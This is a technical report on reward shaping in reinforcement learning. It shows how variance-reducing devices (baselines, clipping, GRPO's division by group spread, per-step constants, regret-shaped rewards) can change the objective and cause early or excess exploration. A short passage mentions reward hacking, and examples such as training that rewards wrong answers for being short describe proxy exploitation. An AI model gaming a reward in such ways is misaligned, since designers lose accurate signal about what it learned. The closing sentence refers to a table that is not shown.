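# Shaped rewards as proxies in reinforcement learning: how rewards meant to reduce variance can lead to early exploitation

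## What are shaped rewards, and what does it mean to exploit too early?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high scores become more common. Reward shaping means adding to the task's reward, or replacing it, to make this learning easier. Designers often do this because rewards are noisy. The same action can score well once and badly the next time, so training needs many repetitions to find out which actions are good. A steadier reward reduces the number of repetitions, but the program may also learn something slightly different from it, and might learn to stop trying alternatives too soon.

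Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard picture. An agent interacts with an environment. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses, turns what it has observed into an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. A reward function attaches a number to each step, and the aim is a policy whose expected sum of rewards is as high as possible. The sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run) is the return. Many methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

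$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent of its value, and a reward fifty steps away counts for about 8 percent. With γ = 0, only the reward at the present step counts, so the agent has no reason to do anything whose benefit comes later, which usually includes trying an unfamiliar option.

The intended objective is what the designer wants to maximise, here usually the total reward over the whole period of use. A proxy, such as a shaped reward, is a measurable signal that training optimises instead. Only some proxies have the same best policy as the intended objective.

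### The bandit problem

The simplest setting in which an agent can stop exploring too early is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) starts with a version in which an algorithm has K arms and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm pulls one arm and sees only that arm's payoff. Each arm's payoffs come from a fixed distribution that the algorithm does not know. A news site choosing which headline to show each visitor faces a problem of this form, with headlines as arms and clicks as payoffs. An instance is one particular bandit, with its own fixed and hidden average payoffs.

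In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such problems. At every turn, the model reads a short text listing each arm's number of pulls and average payoff, then names the arm to pull next. The second and third columns below come from one of their example prompts, which describes a five-armed bandit after 20 pulls. The hidden averages are invented, because the prompt doesn't show the real ones.

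| Arm | Pulls | Average payoff so far | Hidden average (supposed) | Gap to the best arm | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.249 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.281 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.790 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.015 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Regret measures how much the choices have cost. For a single pull it is the average payoff of the best arm minus the average payoff of the arm pulled, and for a run it is the sum:

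$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here μ* is the best arm's average payoff, and μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the arm pulled in round t. Under the assumed averages, twenty pulls of arm 2 would have an expected total of 22. The pulls in the table have an expected total of 15.2, so the regret is 6.8, which is also the sum of the last column. Because regret is calculated from the hidden averages rather than the payoffs received, a lucky payoff from a bad arm does not lower it.

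### Greedy choice and UCB

Exploitation means choosing the option that has given the best rewards so far, while exploration means choosing a different one to learn about it. The greedy rule always exploits, so it pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, which is arm 4 in the table.

That would be a mistake, though not an obvious one. If single payoffs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the average of seven payoffs has a standard error of about 0.38, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.53. The observed difference between arms 4 and 2 is only 0.225, which is little evidence that either arm is better. But suppose the greedy rule keeps pulling arm 4, and its payoffs keep averaging about 0.9. Arm 4's average then drifts down from 1.015 towards 0.9, while arm 2's stays at 0.790 because it gets no new payoffs. Arm 4's average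 stays higher, so the rule never returns to arm 2, the best arm. It loses an average of 0.2 per pull, which adds up to a further 6 over the next 30 pulls, or 56 over the next 280.

Early exploitation means settling on the option that looks best before the evidence justifies it. An agent that overrates a bad arm will pull it, see poor payoffs and correct the error, but an agent that underrates a good arm stops collecting the data that would correct its estimate. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives a simple example in which the agent pulls each arm once. If the good arm returns 0 and another arm returns 1, the greedy rule never tries the good arm again. This happens with some fixed probability however long the run is, so the greedy rule's regret generally grows in proportion to the number of pulls, as *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) notes.

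An algorithm can avoid the trap by giving credit for uncertainty. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$Q_t(a) + C \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where Q_t(a) is arm a's average payoff so far, N_t(a) is the number of times the algorithm has pulled it, t is the number of pulls of all arms together, and C sets how much exploration the rule does. The second term is a bonus. It shrinks as an arm accumulates pulls and grows slowly while the arm sits idle. Slivkins derives its shape from a bound on how far an average of N payoffs is likely to stray from the truth, so that the whole expression is an optimistic but believable guess at the arm's real average. An arm can score high because it has paid well or because little is known about it, and as he remarks, either reason makes it worth pulling.

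Chen and colleagues use C = 0.5. With the table's figures, arm 4 has an index of 1.34 and arm 2 has an index of 1.12, so for now UCB makes the same choice as the greedy rule. If arm 4 gives a reward of 0.9 each time, then after 14 more pulls its index has fallen to 1.143 while arm 2's has risen to 1.145, and the next pull goes to arm 2. A larger C makes UCB explore sooner. The original version of the algorithm is equivalent to using C = √2 for rewards between 0 and 1. With that setting, the next pull would go to arm 0, which has been pulled only once. With a suitable bonus, UCB's expected regret grows no faster than roughly √(KT log T), so the average regret per pull falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

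### How training changes a policy

A person wrote the UCB rule. Reinforcement learning can also find a rule, by adjusting the parameters θ of a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. Policy-gradient methods do this in a loop. They run the current policy, record what it did and what followed, and then make the actions with good consequences more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(G_t - b)$$

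The term π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave the action it took in situation s_t. Its gradient is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. The return G_t sets how far to move, α is a step size, and b is a baseline. With b = 0, this is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares it to supervised learning in which the labels are the actions the policy took, weighted by how well they turned out.

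The weakness of this method is that each update depends on which episodes were sampled, and a different sample would have given a different update. Noisy payoffs make this much worse. If every payoff carries independent noise of standard deviation 1, the total of 50 pulls has noise of standard deviation √50, about 7.1, while moving one pull from arm 4 to arm 2 in the example raises the expected total by only 0.2. If we simply compared totals, we would need about 10,000 episodes with the change and 10,000 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Actual training uses episodes more efficiently than that. Chen and colleagues discount at 0.95 from one pull to the next, which by itself cuts the noise in the return from the first pull to about 3.2, but each of their updates uses only 64 episodes.

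The baseline removes some of the variation without changing the average update. Suppose a policy with a single parameter picks action A or action B with equal probability, where A always returns 10 and B always returns 11. In the simplest (logistic) version, choosing B gives a gradient of +0.5 and choosing A gives −0.5, with positive numbers favouring B. Without a baseline, the update is +5.5 after B and −5 after A. The average, +0.25, correctly favours B, but each single update is far from it. With a baseline of 10.5 subtracted from the returns, the update is +0.25 after either action, so the average is the same and the variance is zero. This works because the gradients average to zero over the policy's choices, and multiplying them all by the same number keeps that average at zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the method with the condition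 that the baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action.

But a baseline of this kind can't predict the random part of the next payoff. If A's payoff averages 10 but varies by 1 from pull to pull, that variation stays in G_t. To remove it, the designer has to change the reward itself. Chen and colleagues do this with a regret-shaped reward, which scores each pull from 0 to 1 using the hidden average payoffs instead of the payoff received.

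### Learning to explore

The designer computes such a reward from averages the agent is not supposed to know, so with one fixed bandit it would give away the answer, and training would soon produce a network that always picks the best arm. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) instead trained a recurrent neural network on a long series of randomly generated bandits and let it keep a memory within each one. The weights changed slowly across many bandits, while the memory adapted quickly to each one as payoffs arrived. Since the best arm was different each time, no fixed answer could score well, and the weights had to encode a procedure for finding the good arm.

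That network received no separate reward for exploring. Its only reward was the payoffs, and it was trained to maximise their total over its whole time with an instance, which is equivalent to minimising regret. On new instances with five arms, 100 pulls and payoffs of 0 or 1, it collected 78.7 on average, against 78.0 for UCB and 74.8 for the greedy rule. So a plain reward can be enough to produce exploration if the objective covers a long enough future. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, the network collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a method close to the theoretical optimum. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's results, which showed that the network could represent the better policy but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

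Chen and colleagues apply the idea to language models, using the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Each training step draws 64 new five-armed bandit instances and plays 50 pulls on each, for a total of 32,000 instances over 500 steps. Because the instances are always new, the model can only learn a general way to use the summary of pulls and averages to decide when to stop exploring.

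This arrangement uses each raw payoff twice. The payoff enters the training update, where its randomness makes the direction of learning unreliable, and the summary given to the model, where its randomness makes it uncertain which arm is best. Larger batches or a cleaner reward reduce the noise in the updates, and that noise is gone once training ends. The uncertainty about the arms is part of the task. Only pulling arms reduces it, and it returns in full with every new instance, even after training. The regret-shaped reward replaces the payoff in the update but not in the summary. A model trained on it must still estimate arm 2's value from seven noisy payoffs, so exploring is exactly as useful as before.

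"Exploitation" here has its bandit meaning. Writers on AI safety also use the word for reward hacking, which means abusing a flaw in a reward. An agent that settles on arm 4 after 20 pulls isn't reward hacking, and it may be pursuing the designer's intended goal but doing it badly.

A reward that a designer introduces only to reduce noise in training could still make the agent explore too little, even though reducing noise in the updates does not change the summary. An exploratory pull usually brings an immediate loss, and any benefit comes later, through better choices. A reward that measures the immediate loss with perfect clarity does not make the later benefit any easier to trace.

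## Which ways of reducing variance leave the objective unchanged, and which alter it?

Two different things go by the name of variance, and only one of them gets in the way of learning. The payoff of a single arm varies from pull to pull, which is noise. The average payoffs of the arms also differ from one another, and training has to pick up exactly those differences. If a policy chooses arm a with probability π(a), the variance of its next payoff is the sum of the two:

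$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\sigma_a^2 \;+\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,(\mu_a - \bar\mu)^2$$

Here σ_a² is the noise variance of arm a, μ_a is its average payoff, and μ̄ is the policy's average payoff over all arms. If a policy picks each of the five arms in the earlier table equally often, and the noise again has standard deviation 1, the noise term is 1 and the signal term is 0.18, so about 85 percent of the variance is noise. A useful way of reducing variance removes the noise term and keeps the signal term. Multiplying every payoff by 0.1 cuts the total variance a hundredfold but leaves the arms exactly as hard to tell apart.

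Too little variance in the reward can also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. In their setup a given answer always gets the same score, so the variance contains no payoff noise and measures only how much scores differ among the answers the policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound on training time tenfold. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can have this problem, because it can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score.

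To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a separate high-quality reward model in place of true human preferences. One of their reward models ranked all answers perfectly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary learned reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The model with perfect rankings raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The sample is small, and the researchers built one of the six models to make the point. High variance speeds up progress towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Longer training with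 the learned reward models also made the true reward level off sooner, and sometimes fall.

### Three changes that keep the best policy

Subtracting an action-independent baseline is safe, as the earlier example with actions A and B illustrated. In any situation s, its expected contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

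The first step uses the fact that π∇log π equals ∇π, and the second that the probabilities always add up to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation for language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The derivation relies on the baseline not depending on the action. If a designer subtracted each arm's own average from its payoff, every arm would score zero on average and the policy would learn nothing. A valid baseline doesn't change the objective that the average update follows, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can still affect which policy training ends up with.

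Replacing a noisy payoff by its known average is also safe. Once the history and the choice of arm at pull k are fixed, the only random part of the payoff r_k is its noise, and its average is μ(a_k). So for any earlier or simultaneous choice a_t,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, r_k\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \mu(a_k)\big]$$

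Replacing each payoff in the reward with its true average leaves the expected update unchanged for every policy, with or without discounting. In the 50-pull example, payoff noise with a standard deviation of about 7.1 disappears from the total, leaving only the variation from different choices. The designer needs to know the true averages, which usually means training in a simulation, and the agent must still see the raw payoffs. The regret-shaped reward of Chen and colleagues starts from the true averages but also rescales them separately for each instance, and this argument doesn't cover the rescaling.

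Potential-based shaping adds something to the reward instead of cleaning it. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in that score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form preserves the optimal policies, whatever the environment and whatever the original reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), who restate the theorem in *BAMDP Shaping*, note that other shaping rewards generally do change which policy is best. The reason is visible when we add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps:

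$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

This sum telescopes, because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last term goes to zero if the episode never ends, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. In a finite episode, the designer can remove it by setting the potential of the end state to zero. What remains is −φ(s_0), which is the same for every policy because the agent has no control over s_0. A robot that gets a bonus for each step towards a goal, with no deduction for steps away from it, can collect bonuses by walking back and forth. If the bonus comes from a potential and there is no discounting, a step back subtracts exactly what the step forward added.

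In a bandit, the state that matters is what the agent has learned, and Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole history. Suppose φ is the number of different arms pulled so far, with γ = 0.95. Trying a third arm then earns a bonus of 0.95 × 3 − 2 = 0.85. Repeating one of the three brings a penalty of 0.15, and once all five arms have been tried, each further pull brings a penalty of 0.25. These later penalties cancel most of the early bonuses for exploring. Over 50 pulls, the discounted total is 0.38 for an agent that has tried all five arms and 0.08 for one that has tried a single arm. The difference disappears if the potential drops to zero after the last pull.

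The ideal potential is the state's optimal value, which is the expected return of the best policy from that state. The reward plus the shaping term then averages zero for the best action and less than zero for every other action, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would still choose correctly. The shaped reward for an exploratory pull would include its later benefit immediately. A designer who knew this function would have little need for training, but a rough version could help in the same way without changing which policy is best.

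### Clipping

Clipping limits every reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1. This keeps a single large reward from producing a huge update, but it can change which action is best. Suppose a risky arm gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, while a sure arm always gives 1. The risky arm averages 3 before clipping but only 0.3 when rewards are capped at 1, while the sure arm averages 1 in both cases. The cap reduces the standard deviation of the risky arm's reward from about 4.6 to about 0.46, but a policy that is optimal for the clipped reward chooses the sure arm and so averages 2 less raw reward per pull.

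The best-known case of reward clipping is DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games with a single set of training parameters. Because scores differ so much from game to game, DQN clipped all rewards to between -1 and 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where rewards never fall outside that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost from 100 to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. The program then maximises how often it scores instead of how much, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*.

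Instead of clipping rewards, a method called Pop-Art leaves them unchanged and rescales the targets that the network learns to predict. It normalises these targets by tracking their average and spread, and adjusts the network's last layer at the same time so that changing the scale doesn't change its predictions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with clipping showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 percent but the mean was 34 percent, which suggests very large gains in a few games.

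Clipping also led to higher scores in some games. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly and move up a level, which earns many points at once. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, because both agents planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead and the agent with the correct reward pursued large immediate gains instead of the better long-term strategy. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. A proxy can therefore outperform the true reward when it happens to offset another flaw in training, but it may not do so in a new task.

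Clipping rewards helps with large differences in reward scale between games, but Pop-Art can handle them without changing the objective. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports results for single agents trained on all 57 Atari games together. Without Pop-Art, the median score was at most 60 percent of human level with clipping and close to 0 percent without it. With Pop-Art, it was 110 percent with clipping and 101 percent without. Later Atari agents mostly switched to compressing the predicted values, which had performed significantly better than Pop-Art according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

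### Dividing by the spread within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to train language models on questions with checkable answers. The model answers each question several times, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the update weights each answer by its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The mean reward of a group of answers is a baseline, though strictly speaking it breaks the rule about independence because it includes the answer's own reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, compared with using the mean of the other answers, this only multiplies the advantage by (G−1)/G, where G is the group size. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8, which is equivalent to taking a slightly smaller step.

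The division does change the objective. If the model solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation of a large group's rewards is √(p(1−p)), so dividing by it gives the question a weight of

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

GRPO gives a weight of 7.1 to a question solved 2 percent of the time and a weight of 2 to one solved half the time. Questions that the model nearly always solves get the same extra weight as those it nearly always fails. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. Bay and Yearick, crediting earlier work, explain that in the limit of large groups GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a question, instead of the average of p itself. Suppose an update would raise one question from 2 to 3 percent and lower another from 50 to 47 percent. The success rates fall by two points in total, but GRPO still favours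 the update because the first question adds 0.064 to the arcsine objective and the second subtracts only 0.060. A model that can learn to solve every question reaches the same optimum under either objective. The difference matters when questions compete for limited capacity or training time.

The effect is much weaker with real group sizes. Eight attempts at a question with a 2 percent success rate all fail about 85 percent of the time, in which case every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Averaged over all groups of eight, Bay and Yearick's formula gives weights of about 2.6 and 1.9 instead of 7.1 and 2. They also applied their analysis to an existing language model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9 to 24.7 percent in the large-group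 limit, but only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent in a simulated run with groups of eight. In that simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached a 99 percent success rate with GRPO, compared with 88 percent without the division. However, each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so training on one problem could not interfere with another the way it does inside one network.

Other papers disagree about how much the division matters. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that GRPO-style advantages made no difference to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, except on extremely difficult problems. But they trained each model on one problem at a time, so their experiments couldn't reveal a bias in how different problems are weighted. *DisCO* (2025) argues that removing the division, as Liu and colleagues do in a version called Dr. GRPO,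 still leaves each question with a weight of p(1−p), where p is the success rate. That factor arises because the success rate responds slowly to training when it is close to 0 or 1. Removing the division restores the objective if the designer intended to maximize the average success rate. Neither version suits a designer who wants equal progress on all questions.

There is also a bias that the division rescales but doesn't remove. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers only groups with both right and wrong answers, since the others provide no signal. For a question with a 2 percent success rate, such a group of eight contains at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, while the true mean is 0.02. Before the division, a right answer therefore gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.98.

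When rewards have more than two levels, dividing by the standard deviation can reverse which arm training favours. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. In a pair with one pull of each arm, the arm that always pays 1 beats the arm that pays 10 with probability 0.3 in 70 percent of cases, and its wins count as much as its losses. Training therefore moves towards the sure arm, as it does under clipping, even though the other arm pays more on average. For a single question, this reversal disappears in very large groups, where the standard deviation approaches a constant and only changes the step size.

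Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify differences that the designer meant to be minor. Suppose eight answers are all wrong, and a small bonus for brevity gives four of them 0.02 and the other four nothing. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as they would be if half the answers were right and half were wrong. *EFRame* (2025) describes this failure, in which training rewards wrong answers merely for being short, and recommends plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

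### Constants when the agent controls the length

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when episodes have a fixed length. Chen and colleagues' bandit runs always last 50 pulls, so an extra 0.5 per pull adds 25 to the undiscounted return of every policy. If the agent can decide when to stop, a positive constant favors longer episodes. Suppose a good plan earns 0.5 per turn and finishes in three turns, for a total of 1.5, while a useless plan earns nothing for ten turns. If the designer adds 0.5 to each reward, perhaps to avoid zeros, the good plan's total rises to 3 and the useless plan's to 5. Any constant above about 0.21 reverses the order.

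A negative constant instead gives an agent that can end its search at any time a reason to settle for the best option found so far, because each further look slightly reduces its total reward. Stopping early is right if the penalty matches the real downside of looking further. But if the designer subtracted the constant only to centre the rewards around zero, the agent exploits early because of that centring.

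Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the objective, because the constant accumulates over all the later steps, and the number of those steps depends on the action. A baseline avoids this because it is subtracted from the return and has the same value whichever action the agent took. Potential-based shaping shows how to make a per-step constant harmless. With γ = 0.95, a potential of −10 in every non-terminal state adds 0.5 to the reward at each step except the last, which leads to an end state with potential zero and adds 10. That 10 equals the discounted sum of 0.5 per step forever, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the episode.

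Language models control the length of their episodes. An episode usually runs until the model produces a token that ends its answer or the episode reaches a maximum length (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). The reward typically comes only at the end, so the problem arises when a designer adds a reward for each token or turn.

GRPO had a related fault even without such rewards. Its original form divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. The division therefore penalises long wrong answers less, and it favours short right answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source training programs they checked that used PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't contain it. When they removed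 both this division and the one by the standard deviation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Because they removed the two together, the experiment can't show how much the difficulty weighting contributed, though removing the division by length would be expected to shorten wrong answers.

### Paying individuals instead of the team

When several agents work together and each is rewarded for the team's result, each agent's reward is noisy because it also depends on what the others did. Suppose five teammates each produce a result with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and one of them improves its own result by 1. In that agent's own result, the improvement is as large as the noise. In the team average, the improvement shrinks to 0.2 but the noise shrinks only to 0.45, so the agent needs about five times as many episodes to detect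 the improvement.

OpenAI Five, the system of five cooperating agents in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had a setting called team spirit that controlled how far teammates shared their rewards. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the developers kept it low early in training, which reduced gradient variance and helped the agents improve their mechanical and tactical skills. They later raised it so that the agents would play for the whole team's success.

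Individual pay changes the objective, and exploration is one of the things it discourages. Imagine that one agent scouts an unknown part of the map. This costs the scout 1 and gives every member of the team, including the scout, information worth 0.4. The team gains 1 overall, but the scout loses 0.6. If the agent's reward is a mixture with weight τ on the team average and 1 − τ on its own result, scouting pays

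$$(1-\tau)(-0.6) + \tau\,(0.2) = -0.6 + 0.8\,\tau$$

which is positive only when τ is above 0.75. Below that, each agent does better by leaving the exploring to someone else. Raising τ during training corrects the objective in the end, provided that the agents still try scouting often enough by then to find out that it has begun to pay.

| Device | What it does to the objective | Which way it biases behaviour |
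|---|---|---|
| Subtracting an action-independent baseline | Nothing; the average update is the same | Neither way on average |
| Replacing a payoff by its true average | Nothing, if the agent still sees the raw payoffs | Neither way on average |
| Potential-based shaping | Shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, if the end state has potential zero | Can steer early training; the best policy stays the same |
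| Clipping rewards | Counts how often rewards come and largely ignores their size | Towards small, frequent rewards and away from rare, large ones |
| Dividing by the spread within a group | Gives more weight to questions with success rates near 0 or 1; in pairs, keeps only which reward was larger | Towards very hard and very easy questions; in pairs, towards options that usually win |
| Adding a constant per step when the agent controls the length | Adds a payment or a charge for going on | Towards long episodes if positive, towards stopping early if negative |
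| Paying individuals instead of the team | Replaces the team's total with each agent's own result | Towards private gain and away from exploring for others |

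## What does a regret-shaped reward pay for, and does it keep the best policy the same?

For each pull, Chen and colleagues calculate the regret-shaped reward (their name for it is the strategic reward) from the hidden averages of the instance:

$$\tilde r(a) = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_{\min}}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}} = 1 - \frac{\mu^* - \mu_a}{\mu^* - \mu_{\min}}$$

Here μ_a is the average payoff of the chosen arm, μ* that of the best arm and μ_min that of the worst. In the second form, the numerator is the regret of the pull and the denominator is the largest regret possible in that instance. In the earlier five-armed example, the assumed hidden averages range from 0 to 1.1, so the arms score 0, 0.27, 1, 0.18 and 0.82. A pull of arm 2, the best arm, always scores 1, even when the payoff was poor.

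Chen and colleagues write that the regret-shaped reward reduces variance but "theoretically does not alter the optimal policy to which the agent converges". The formula replaces the raw payoff with its average, subtracts the worst arm's average, and divides by the range between the best and worst arms. Of these three steps, only the division can change the best policy.

### Replacing payoffs and subtracting a constant

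As the earlier derivation showed, replacing each payoff with its true average removes noise without favouring any policy. Chen and colleagues compare this step to a control variate, which reduces noise by subtracting a random quantity whose average is known. Here that quantity is the payoff's noise.

Subtracting a constant is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, and this stays true when the constant differs between instances. Let θ stand for the instance, m_θ for the average of its worst arm and T for the number of pulls. Then

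$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\mu_\theta(a_t) - m_\theta\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\mu_\theta(a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}[m_\theta]\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy as long as T is fixed. With 50 pulls and a discount factor of 0.95, it is 18.5 times the average of m_θ. The subtraction still helps training, because it removes differences between instances. If every arm in one instance averages above 1 and every arm in another averages below 0, without the subtraction even a bad choice in the first instance gets a higher average reward than a good choice in the second.

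Chen and colleagues call this step baseline subtraction and cite *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent*. In that paper, Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues (2020) trained bandit policies on instances sampled from an unknown distribution. They didn't divide the regret by anything, so their work supports the subtraction but not the rescaling.

The constant the designer subtracts does matter for invalid answers. Sometimes the training program can't extract a choice of arm from a language model's reply, and Chen and colleagues give such replies a reward of 0. The worst arm also scores 0, so an invalid reply never scores more than a real pull. If they had subtracted the best arm's average instead, every real pull would score 0 or less, and an invalid reply would score as high as the best arm.

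### Dividing by the range

Dividing all the rewards in one instance by the same positive number can't change which policy is best for that instance. An agent that knew its instance could therefore ignore the division. But an agent that doesn't know has to use one policy for all the instances that are consistent with what it has seen, and a policy that does better in some of them may do worse in others. The division changes how much each gain or loss counts. If p(θ) is the probability of an instance, D_θ its range and G_θ(π) the expected raw return of policy π in it, then, leaving out the harmless constant, the agent maximises

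$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\frac{G_\theta(\pi)}{D_\theta}$$

The best policy under this reward is the one that would be best under the raw reward if instances were drawn in proportion to p(θ)/D_θ. The agent therefore learns to behave as if instances with a narrow range were more common than they are. GRPO reweights questions in a similar way when it divides by the spread of rewards within a group.

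The following counterexample is original to this report. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives 0.4 in 90 percent of instances and 3.5 in the other 10 percent, and its reward stays the same within an instance. The agent knows all this but not which kind of instance it has. One pull of B reveals which kind it is, so only two policies need comparing. The agent can try B once at the start and then keep the better arm, or it can pull A every time.

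In raw reward, the first pull of B pays 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.71 on average. Each later pull pays 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80, because the agent then picks the better arm. Over T pulls the total is

$$0.71 + 0.80\,(T-1) = 0.80\,T - 0.09$$

while never trying B earns 0.5T. Trying B is better for any number of pulls, even a single one.

The regret-shaped reward gives 1 to the better arm and 0 to the worse one, however large the difference. The first pull of B therefore scores 0.1 on average and each later pull scores 1, for a total of T − 0.9. Always pulling A scores 0.9T, because A is the better arm in 90 percent of instances. Trying B therefore scores higher only if T exceeds 9. With five pulls, the regret-shaped total is 4.1 for trying B and 4.5 for never trying it, so the best policy under this reward never explores. That policy earns 2.5 in raw reward, over a third less than the 3.91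 earned by trying B.

The range is 0.1 in common instances and 3 in rare ones, so dividing by it gives each common instance 30 times the weight of each rare one. This is equivalent to lowering the chance that B is the better arm from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent.

The division can also cause too much exploration. Suppose instead that B gives a reward of 0.6 in 10 percent of instances and −9.5 in the other 90 percent. Trying B once then earns an average raw total of 0.51T − 9, which exceeds the 0.5T from never trying B only when T is above 900. The regret-shaped totals are still T − 0.9 for trying B and 0.9T for never trying it, so under that reward trying B is better whenever T is above 9. Over 50 pulls, an agent trained to optimality on the regret-shaped reward would try B and earn 16.5 in raw reward on average, compared with 25 if it never tried B.

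Both results follow from one formula. Let B be better than A by g with probability p, and worse by ℓ otherwise. Trying B gains g on every pull in the good case and loses ℓ once in the bad case, so it pays when

$$T > \frac{(1-p)\,\ell}{p\,g} \;\;\text{(raw reward)}, \qquad T > \frac{1-p}{p} \;\;\text{(regret-shaped reward)}$$

The regret-shaped reward leads to too little exploration when the possible gain g is larger than the possible loss ℓ, and too much when g is smaller. The two thresholds are equal when g = ℓ. The table also includes a case where B's good payoff is only 1.0.

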